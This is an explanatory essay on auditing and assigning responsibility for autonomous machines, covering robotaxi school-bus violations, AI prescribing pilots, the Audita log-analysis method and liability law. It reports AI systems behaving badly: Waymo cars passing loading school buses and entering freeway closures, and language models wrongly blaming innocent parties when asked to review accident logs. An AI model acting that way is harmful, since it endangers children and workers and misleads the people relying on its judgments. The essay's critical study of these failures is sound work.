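Another way to judge a decision is to list what a careful driver should do and check whether the car does it. The list can include slowing down where the pavement is hidden, but somebody has to decide how much slowing is enough, and drivers in different countries would give different answers.

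GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard, taking national differences into account. A later draft describes the careful driver as a general concept that manufacturers may apply using reference drivers, behaviour-based methods or a combination. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft does not presume that any one approach is better, and it advises care in selecting and interpreting any data on the driving population.

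This flexibility is understandable while the methods are immature, but it lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that its car is most likely to pass. The Santa Monica car apparently did better than a reference driver, but it could well fail a behavioural test that required it to slow down for the queue. An approval authority should therefore ask for both, using the reference driver to judge how the car responds to a visible danger and the behavioural test to judge how it drove beforehand.

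### Running the case again

A forum can test such arguments by replaying the recorded case with a different approach speed. Engineers should first run it unchanged to check that the replay reproduces what the car did. If the collision no longer happens at the new speed, the speed made a difference.

To test whether the car's speed was careful, the replay should put the car in the same position at the moment the girl appears and change only its speed. If the car had instead driven up 24th Street at 25 miles per hour, it would probably have passed the queue before she stepped out, but that wouldn't show that 25 was a careful speed. The engineers also have to decide what the girl does next in the replay, because the recording shows only her response to a car at 17 miles per hour. She might have stopped or run faster if the car had approached differently.

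Some software makes replay harder. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of its paper, Japan is concerned that these systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. If the software behaves differently each time, engineers have to run each version many times and compare how often the collision happens.

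### Dividing responsibility among several machines

A replay that changes one thing can also mislead when several machines are involved. Suppose two programs in a warehouse each order a robot arm to move while a worker is within reach, and either order alone would have moved it. If reviewers remove just one of the orders, whichever it is, the arm still moves, so they could wrongly conclude that neither program was responsible.

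Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present a system for dividing responsibility in such cases. Every machine or program signs its messages, and each message cites the earlier ones it acts on and states the effect it is meant to have. The system stores them all in a tamper-evident log. After an accident, it works through the log as follows:

1. It discards any command whose effect never reached the accident. An order to an arm that was already locked, for example, could not have hurt anyone.
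2. It grades the remaining causes with Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. The two warehouse programs get 1/2 each. A missing message, such as a halt that a supervisor should have sent, can be a cause as well.
3. It replays the case without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls.
4. It checks whether each participant broke a duty that somebody had registered for it beforehand. Only a participant that broke a duty and also helped cause the accident counts as culpable.

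Du and Chen first tried this on a team of language models solving school maths problems, with deliberately planted faults. They measured error as the distance between the responsibility a method reported and the true responsibility. Audita's error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named one culprit. At least 95% of the failures had two causes, a program that made the mistake and another that should have caught it, so naming only one missed the other.

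They also built a collection of more than 1,000 simulated accidents, based on patterns in 42 public records of real robot accidents. Audita made no errors on any of the five main patterns, partly because the "true" answers use the same definition of responsibility that the program calculates. The results show that Audita applies this definition correctly, but not that a court would agree with it.

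The tests on blameless accidents are more persuasive. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita blamed no one. Language models asked to judge the same accidents blamed someone every time, even though the question offered "NONE" as an answer. In another set of 74 cases, a machine hit a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the order to halt. Audita identified the missing order in every case. The language models blamed an innocent participant in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the question listed the supervisor who had not sent the order among the suspects. A company that asks a chatbot to review its accident logs should therefore expect it to blame someone even when nobody was at fault.

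Audita assumes that engineers can rerun the software exactly, that the machines influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals the signing keys. Exact reruns are difficult even in a laboratory. A server that handles several requests at once can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so Du and Chen ran each replay alone on an idle machine. When they applied a reduced version of the method to 184 logs that nobody could rerun, it identified the responsible program 41% of the time, no better than language models.

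The second assumption fits robots badly, because they affect each other through the physical world. One delivery robot can block another's view without sending it a message. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded messages, Audita missed some of the responsibility but did not assign it to the wrong participants. Computation also doubles with each additional suspect, and Audita can handle only about eight if it must answer within a second. An investigator can wait longer than that, but a pile-up with forty suspects would still take too long. All the evidence so far comes from simulations and software, not physical robots.

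The verdict also depends heavily on the registered duties. When Du and Chen kept a case's facts the same but changed the registered standard, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita would clear the Santa Monica car if its only registered duty were to stay under the posted limit, but the same drive would be a breach if the duty were to pass a school queue at 12 miles per hour or less. A company that writes its own duties could make them so lax that its cars would almost never be found in breach, so somebody else should have to approve the duties before the cars are deployed.

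## Auditing many decisions and changing what a robot may do

Reviewing a single case can reveal a fault, but finding out how common the fault is requires counting similar decisions. A forum could establish exactly why a Waymo car drove past a loading school bus in Austin and still not know whether the company's cars pass one such bus in ten or one in ten thousand. If they pass one in ten, they should not drive near schools, but if they pass one in ten thousand, they probably break the law less often than the drivers around them.

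NHTSA also began with a single case, opening an inquiry in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the inquiry, Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles of driving in July and were adding about two million a week, so similar incidents had very probably happened already. That was a sensible guess, but an audit would measure how often such incidents happened.

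### Choosing which decisions to review

Decisions that lead to crashes are the easiest to find, but they are a poor sample of the rest. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), written by Waymo, links 12 traffic citations and no collisions to a fault in how the company's cars behaved around school buses. An auditor who read only crash reports would have missed that fault.

An audit therefore has to include decisions that harmed nobody, and the auditor should pick them at random. If every log entry is numbered and the company has already filed a code for each entry with a regulator, the auditor can request entries by number. The company then can't swap an awkward entry for a better one.

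A random sample of all decisions can still miss the ones that matter. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus. A sample of 3,000 decisions would have a 74% chance of containing no school bus. An auditor can avoid this by listing the dangerous kinds of situation beforehand, such as school buses, roadworks and emergency scenes, and drawing a separate sample from each. The auditor can still estimate a rate for the whole fleet by weighting the results. If the auditor reviews one school-bus decision in ten and one ordinary lane change in 10,000, each mistake found near a school bus counts as about ten, and each bad lane change as about 10,000.

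The auditor can use the same samples to check calibration. If the software put the chance that a stopped bus was loading at 2% on 1,000 occasions, about 20 of those buses should turn out to have been loading. Video from just before and after each decision would usually show whether the bus was loading. If 60 were, the software is underestimating that chance by a factor of three, and bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

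Even when the total matches the prediction, the estimates can be wrong in particular conditions. Suppose the weather was dry on 900 of those occasions and wet on the other 100, and that the bus was loading on 9 of the dry occasions and 11 of the wet ones. The total is 20, exactly as the software predicted, but the true rate in the rain was 11%, more than five times the estimate.

### How many clean reviews are enough

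If the software gets a share p of some kind of decision wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in n reviewed decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the error rate at which that chance is 5%, which is about 3/n unless the sample is small. After 3,000 reviews with no mistakes, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the software gets at most 1 such decision in 1,000 wrong. The same calculation gives the run of 149 answers without a mistake that would support an error rate below 2% for remote agents.

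Each mistake the auditor finds raises the number of reviews needed to support the same claim. With one mistake the 3 becomes about 4.7, which means roughly 4,700 reviews, and with two it becomes about 6.3, or roughly 6,300 reviews. The auditor also has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes a lucky result more likely.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. An auditor can estimate the share they notice by adding known mistakes to the decisions under review. The decisions also have to be independent and representative of future ones. Three thousand decisions from one evening's power cut are closer to a single large test than to 3,000 small ones, because every car faces the same conditions with the same software. Records from July are of little use for judging how the cars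 treat school buses, because few school buses run then.

Dividing the decisions into more kinds, and testing each one, produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs 100 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good fleet will fail about five of them. A regulator could then find grounds to restrict any company it disliked. Choosing the kinds before seeing the results, according to how much harm a mistake could do, removes most of that freedom. If the auditor notices a pattern they weren't testing for, they should check whether it holds in new decisions.

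### Utah's prescribing software

A public pilot in Utah loosens review as evidence builds up. It involves prescribing software rather than a robot, but the same arithmetic applies. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

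In an earlier Utah pilot by another company, Doctronic, an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If the reviewers found no mistakes, the records would support the following limits.

| Pilot and stage completed | Clean reviews | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
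|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval in advance | 100 | About 3% |
| Nolla, review afterwards | 500 | About 0.6% |
| Doctronic, review in real time | 250 | About 1.2% |
| Doctronic, review afterwards | 1,250 | About 0.24% |

An error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable for skin creams, since most mistakes would probably mean irritation or a treatment that doesn't work. But some patients are at more risk, such as pregnant patients, for whom certain acne creams are unsuitable. If 2% of patients were pregnant, only about ten of 500 reviews would involve them, and finding no errors in those ten would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26% for this group.

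The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physicians checking Doctronic's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, and then a random sample of about 10%. If that is right, the check is much stronger than 250 reviews in total, which would average little more than one per drug.

Nolla's weekly sample is instead meant to catch changes. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and an update starts causing mistakes in 5% of them. The first week's sample has a 36% chance of missing the fault, but the chance that three weeks of samples all miss it is only about 5%. At 20 reviews a week, it would take almost three years to support a claim that at most 1 in 1,000 prescriptions has a mistake.

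Utah also grades mistakes by severity, and regulators of driverless cars could usefully do the same. Hooper Lundy, another law firm, reports that incidents in Doctronic's pilot have ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" when compared with the supervising clinicians' decisions. Those clinicians may not be fully independent, however, because a doctor who has already seen the software's answer may find it easier to agree.

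The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets Nolla operate for only 12 months and provide only the services in its proposal. Under state law (FindLaw, *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302*), a participant that breaks the terms can lose its place immediately. In reply to the state medical board's criticism of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called each such agreement "a controlled test" of safety and governance.

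### A good average and a bad class of decisions

Waymo has far more evidence than either Utah company. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (*Fortune*, 2026) covers the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, people driving the same journeys would have 100 injury crashes for every 18 involving Waymo's cars, which is a strong argument against taking the whole fleet off the road.

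The figure barely measures how the cars behave around school buses. Passing a loading bus without hitting anyone does not count as an injury crash, so the figure would be the same whether the cars had done it a thousand times or never. Even crashes at buses would barely change it. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, with two at school buses in each case. If Waymo's cars had ten times as many crashes at school buses, their total would rise to 198, and the figure would fall from 82% to 80%.

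Waymo responded to the school-bus complaints partly by citing an average. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, told The Robot Report that the company was proud of having "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers". In the same statement, he admitted that the cars should behave better around school buses and announced a recall.

### The recall that did not end the violations

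The fault came from a software update dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had separate features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After Waymo deployed the update broadly in mid-September, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in the way and drove on.

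Waymo told NHTSA that the first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release, and by 17 November every affected car had it.

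On 2 December the company's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The next day NHTSA formally requested information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) as it tried to find similar incidents. Waymo announced the recall that Friday and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the filing did not change how they drove.

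The violations continued. The Robot Report wrote that the Austin school district complained in a letter about five that happened after Waymo assured it that software updates would solve the problem. The NTSB is investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. The agency later added one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

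On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

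The incident rate may have fallen even if most incidents came after the correction, because the period after it was much longer. About eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the rollout, and almost a year between the rollout and the query. If there were 10 incidents before the correction and 15 after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three-quarters. The fleet was also driving twice as many miles a week by February, though schools were closed for part of the year. Nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can work out the real change, because it depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered. Waymo could count those encounters from its logs.

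The Austin case of 12 January suggests how violations could continue even if a correction worked. That car stopped, asked a remote agent and got a wrong answer, which is a different failure from driving on to get out of a bus's way. Waymo may well have repaired the August fault. Parents want to know whether the cars stay stopped, whatever the cause, so an audit should sample from all encounters with stopped school buses instead of looking only for the fault the company thinks it has fixed. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the correction, but didn't say how many encounters it tested.

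Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. The survey estimate of 39.3 million illegal passes a year works out to about 12 per million miles, since Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year. At that rate, a fleet covering two million miles a week would illegally pass about 24 buses in that week. Austin documented 19 passes by Waymo's cars and Atlanta six, over a much longer period. The comparison is very rough, because school districts catch only some of the passes and the count leaves out most of Waymo's cities, but its cars could easily be better than the average driver here. Being better than average is still too low a standard for a fault that the company can correct in every car within two weeks.

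### Taking away one permission at a time

A regulator can act on its distrust of one kind of decision without taking the whole fleet off the road. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a driverless-car company, after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash, and one crash caused a minor injury. According to The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving robots, the cars had moved into the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA thought this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" as well as insufficient competence.

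Avride replied that its incidents per mile were falling, which is another average. In August it recalled 223 vehicles to replace software that could change lanes or merge without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The new software presumably gives the cars less discretion over how small a gap to accept, but they could still drive on the same streets.

A company can also restrict where and when its cars drive until it has a repair. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its cars' weather limits and updated their maps after finding that they might drive into standing water on faster roads. It later restricted freeway driving because, according to NHTSA, the cars could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles over the construction-zone problem and planned a software update to help them detect and avoid these zones.

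The cars were back on freeways by 5 November, when three of them drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV cited similar incidents in May, and Paoletto noted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) that the DMV acted despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

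Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere else. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars kept driving on city streets.

The freeway ban covers far more road than the fault affects, since construction closures take up only a small part of the network. But a car that fails to recognise closures can't follow an instruction to avoid them, whereas it can use its map to avoid freeways. Avoiding schools at drop-off and pick-up times, as the Austin school district had asked, would have been just as easy, because it takes only a map and a clock.

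California will lift its ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, but the DMV has not published a numerical standard for proving this. Waymo could start by replaying thousands of recorded and staged closures, then drive real freeways with a person at the wheel. The ban appears to allow such drives, because *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) describes restrictions only on the deployment and driverless-testing permits.

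### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace an auditor who finds too many problems. The best evidence on this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly moved some factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements.

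Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. They reported more truthfully under the new system, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The result is still a good reason to have robot companies pay into a common fund and let the regulator assign the auditors.

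Nolla may share patient data with outside auditors vetted by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, provided that it removes identifying details from individual records. Vetting keeps out the least suitable firms, but a company that can choose from an approved list can still pick the most lenient auditor on it.

Robots also need hardware audits, which prescribing software does not. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats software auditing as carrying over unchanged from ordinary AI, and hardware auditing as a new requirement. Brakes wear and camera lenses get scratched, so an audit that finds no problems in 3,000 decisions by new robots is weak evidence about the same robots two winters later.

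### Why a fleet needs a different kind of licence

A medical board licenses doctors individually. It assumes that a doctor who was competent last year is probably competent now, and it can suspend one doctor without affecting the others. Suspending only the car that passed the bus in Austin would have achieved almost nothing, because the rest of the fleet had the same software and relied on the same remote staff. But shared software also makes it easier to repair the whole fleet. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, faster than any medical school could retrain that many doctors.

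Each update may also invalidate earlier evidence. The August release changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' behaviour, and it made them worse at handling stopped school buses. A company therefore can't safely tell from a list of changes which of its old results still hold. Suppose a fleet meets 300 stopped school buses a week. Collecting 3,000 reviews would take ten weeks, so a company that updated its software every six weeks would never collect that many for any one version.

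Replaying old recordings through each new version would recover much of that evidence in a few days, although a recording can't show how other people would have reacted to a different choice. The company could also release the update to a small part of the fleet first and watch the dangerous kinds of situation most closely. An urgent safety correction is an exception, since waiting for proof would keep robots with a known fault on the road.

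The threat of losing a licence can deter a doctor but, as far as anyone knows, not a machine, so a sanction has to penalize the company or withdraw permission to operate. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did. Utah's 12-month limit puts some similar pressure on Nolla, which needs a new agreement to continue.

In the later phases of Doctronic's pilot, the AI will decide alone, but the company will still name its physician as the prescriber, according to Drug Topics (2026). A medical board could then discipline the physician for a decision the physician never saw, while the software kept running unchanged. Nau, an expert quoted in the magazine, expects Utah will have to create licensing rules for the AI prescribers themselves.

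*ARC* (2026) proposes something similar for robots, a digital credential that an authority could suspend or revoke, but leaves open who that authority should be. Giving each robot its own credential would repeat the mistake of suspending one car. The credential would be more useful if it covered a software version and listed the situations in which that version may act, because a regulator could then remove "freeways" or "school zones" for the whole fleet at once.

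## Who pays and who answers for harm

Revoking one of a fleet's permissions protects future pedestrians but doesn't help someone a robot has already injured. Somebody has to pay her medical bills, and she may also want somebody, possibly a different party, to answer for what happened. Philosophers have mostly argued about who should answer, and lawyers about who should pay.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

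In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap. People normally blame the maker or user of a machine only for behaviour they could have controlled or foreseen. A machine that keeps learning in use may do something nobody controlled or foresaw, and Matthias argued that nobody then deserves the blame.

In 2007, Robert Sparrow described the best-known hypothetical example of the problem. An AI-controlled armed aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. No sensor has failed and the orders were clear. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is hard to say whether the programmer, the officer who launched the aircraft or anyone else should stand trial.

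The gap is wider for machines that keep learning. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, points out that engineers can test what software has already learned, but not what it will learn later from data they have never seen. The gap is mostly narrower for driverless taxis. Waymo may not have foreseen that its August 2025 update would send cars past school buses, but it wrote the update and chose to release it.

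One reply to Matthias is that the people who put a robot to work have enough control over its use to answer for the harm it causes. They choose the place, the hour, the software version and the point at which the robot must ask for help. Anyone could have predicted that a child would eventually run into the street near some school, even though no one could have predicted that a particular girl would run into 24th Street in Santa Monica. The court that ruled against the helicopter pilot William Chritton reasoned similarly.

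This makes the company answerable for releasing the robot, which may have been the right decision. Suppose human drivers in a town kill ten people a year, and six of those deaths are somebody's fault. Driverless cars replace them and kill two people a year, in accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Eight fewer people die each year, but two families have nobody to blame. Most people would probably accept that trade, but it doesn't settle who should pay the two families.

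Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, propose closing the responsibility gap before anyone switches a robot on, by having a person publicly agree to answer for whatever it does, including things that person could not foresee. They call this a blank check. If nobody will sign, the robot stays off. Because signers must answer for everything the robot does, they have a strong reason to find out what it might do before they agree. Champagne and Tonkens think this is fairer than looking for a culprit afterwards, which they compare to mob violence.

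The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault, and that nobody can become blameworthy by announcing that they are. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the robot could not have acted at all unless somebody had vouched for it, so the person who signed for it is more than a bystander. That is true, but the signer is still far less guilty than somebody who meant the harm, and imprisoning the signer for an unforeseeable accident would still look unjust.

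A "blank check", or a promise to accept responsibility for whatever harm a robot causes, works better when a company signs it and the penalty is money. In 2015 Volvo promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. If an individual has to sign, an employer could pay somebody junior to do it. The original proposal guarded against this by requiring the signer to have high military or political standing. Doctronic's plan to name a physician as the prescriber of drugs that its AI chose alone has no such safeguard.

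Under strict liability, the law can also make someone pay for harm without blaming them. The traditional example is a tiger's keeper, who must pay for any harm it does, however good the cage was. Asaro discusses a suggestion that the law treat some robots as wild animals and others as domestic ones, and asks how anyone would know that a robot that was still learning had stayed tame.

### The nearest human

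If a company escapes blame, somebody less powerful may get it instead. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who often had little real control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

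Chesterman (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy*, describes how an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking to avoid erratic driving, and had not designed the system to alert the safety driver. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had probably been watching a television show for the previous 20 minutes. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

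Vasquez was at fault, so she is not a pure example of what worries Elish. But Chesterman notes that people who aren't actively driving are unlikely to stay attentive for long. Uber had given her a job that most people would do badly, and had switched off the braking that might have compensated for a lapse in attention.

Remote agents are less able to prevent a crash than Vasquez was, since she could see the road and reach the brake. If a child had run out in front of the Waymo car in Austin, the agent who answered "No" would have been the easiest person to blame.

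The agent probably would not have had to pay. Employers normally cover harm their staff cause in the course of their work, just as police departments pay almost all the damages for their officers. But a company can dismiss the agent, call the incident human error and leave the prompt as it was. A regulator can make that pointless by counting an agent's honest mistake as the company's own, both when it sets a penalty and when it calculates the fleet's error rate.

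### Armed robots

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, applied the responsibility gap to weapons that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The obvious legal tool is command responsibility, which makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Human Rights Watch found an obstacle in each of its requirements:

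- **A crime.** The subordinate must have committed one, and a robot can't, because it has no intent.
- **Knowledge.** The commander must have known about the crime or had alarming information that called for a closer look. Carelessly failing to look for such information isn't enough.
- **Prevention or punishment.** Punishing a robot is meaningless, and it may act too fast for anybody to stop it.
- **Effective control.** A commander may have none if communications fail or the program malfunctions.

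Lawsuits would rarely help either, at least in the United States. The military is immune from claims over its policy choices, combat and acts in foreign countries, and its contractors share much of that protection. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed all 290 people on board. Their relatives could not sue the government or the maker of the weapon. Human Rights Watch concluded that countries should ban fully autonomous weapons.

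The *Vincennes* is an awkward example for the argument, because a human crew made that mistake. Much of the gap in civil law predates the robots. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, had already argued in 2013 that a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular place is accountable for that decision, just as with any other weapon.

Schmitt's reply works well for a commander who knew the weapon was dangerous. It is weaker for one who never asked whether it was, since international criminal law seldom punishes ordinary carelessness, and a commander may escape punishment where a careless driver would not. Human Rights Watch wondered whether an unlawful attack by one robot would put commanders on notice about every other robot with the same program. It surely should, because all of them have the same fault, but commanders would have that notice only after the first attack.

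Another way to fill the gap is to make the state pay. The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should be liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty. Human Rights Watch rejects compensation without fault as a substitute for accountability, because such payments neither punish anybody nor show victims that justice has been done. That objection applies to the roughly $62 million that the United States eventually paid the Flight 655 families without admitting liability. Those families still received more than many relatives of civilians killed by mistake in war, who get nothing.

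Better logs would help less with armed robots than with robotaxis. An outside regulator can demand a taxi company's records, but a military can classify its records and investigate itself, as the Pentagon did after the strike on the school in Minab. If no outside body can examine the records, after-the-fact review can't justify giving a weapon discretion.

### One broken wrist under four rules

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a hospital corridor when a toddler runs out of a side room. The robot stops at once and misses him. A visitor walking close behind trips over it and breaks her wrist, which costs her $40,000 in treatment and lost wages. Engineers later replay the case and agree that stopping was the right choice.

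Under negligence, she must prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The stop itself was reasonable, so she gets nothing unless she can find an earlier mistake, such as the hospital's decision to run robots through a crowded corridor at visiting time.

Under product liability, the visitor must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her fall. Florida's courts use two tests for a defect (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and leaving it out made the product unsafe. The visitor might win by showing that a brake light on the robot's back would have warned her. Under strict liability like that for keeping a tiger, she has to prove only that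 the robot caused her injury.

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman have proposed a further rule for driverless cars. A "computer driver" would owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would pay when the computer driver breached it. Someone hit by a driverless car that ran a red light could then prove their case as they would after any other crash, without hiring experts to find a flaw in a neural network. This matters a great deal for small claims, because the experts could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

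In the hospital case, the rule would compare the robot with a careful porter pushing a trolley. The porter would have stopped too, so the visitor would lose. A human standard may also be too lenient for a robot, which can have rear-facing sensors.

| Rule | What the visitor must prove | Who pays for her wrist | What it encourages the maker to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | Somebody was careless | She does, unless she finds an earlier mistake | Take the precautions that a court is likely to ask about |
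| **Product liability** | The robot had a defect that caused the fall | The maker, if a better design was reasonable | Improve the design and document the alternatives |
| **Computer driver** | The robot behaved less carefully than a person should | She does, because the stop was careful | Match a careful human, but not necessarily do better |
| **Strict liability** | The robot caused the fall | The maker or operator | Take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents |

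An example illustrates the last column. Suppose the maker has 1,000 robots in service, and their sudden stops injure ten visitors a year at $40,000 each. Brake lights would cost $150,000 a year and prevent five of the injuries, saving $200,000. A maker that pays for every injury will fit the lights because they save it $50,000 a year. Under negligence, the lights also pass the Hand formula, but the maker has a financial reason to fit them only if it expects a court to ask whether it should have fitted them.

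No worthwhile precaution would prevent the remaining five injuries a year. Under negligence, the five injured visitors bear the total cost of $200,000. Under strict liability, the maker pays it, which comes to $200 per robot a year. If the maker earns a profit of only $150 a year on each robot, it must raise the price or withdraw the robots. Withdrawing them is reasonable if hospitals don't value the robots enough to pay a price that covers the injuries.

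Strict liability can also lead hospitals to choose the more dangerous option if it applies only to machines. Suppose human porters doing the same work would injure 20 visitors a year, four of them through carelessness. The hospital would pay $160,000 for those four injuries, but it would pay $200,000, through the price of the robots, for the five injuries they cause without fault. Judging by liability alone, it would choose the porters, who injure four times as many people. A better rule would make the hospital pay for every such injury in its corridors, whether a person or a robot caused it.

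### The law in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law. The new directive counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, including defects introduced by their own later updates. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective, so a manufacturer can't escape liability simply by pointing out that the robot learned the behaviour itself. This closes much of the responsibility gap Matthias described, at least for financial compensation.

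An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
- **Withheld evidence.** If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
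- **Broken safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble includes products without the recording equipment that the law requires, which gives the EU's logging duties more force.
- **Obvious malfunction.** She doesn't have to explain why a robot suddenly drove into a wall.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

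The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Some American courts apply similar ones. In *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, Rabb (2026) reported that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product left its control, or that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it. Countries may abolish the second defence. Where they keep it, part of the responsibility gap remains, because a manufacturer could escape liability for a robot defect that no expert could have foreseen.

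A directive generally binds companies only through national law, and member states have until 9 December to pass that law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. She would have to sue under the old law and perhaps claim the difference in compensation from the state.

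The directive also does little for people injured by someone's careless use of a robot that has no defect. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the defendant's carelessness caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law still governs claims based on fault.

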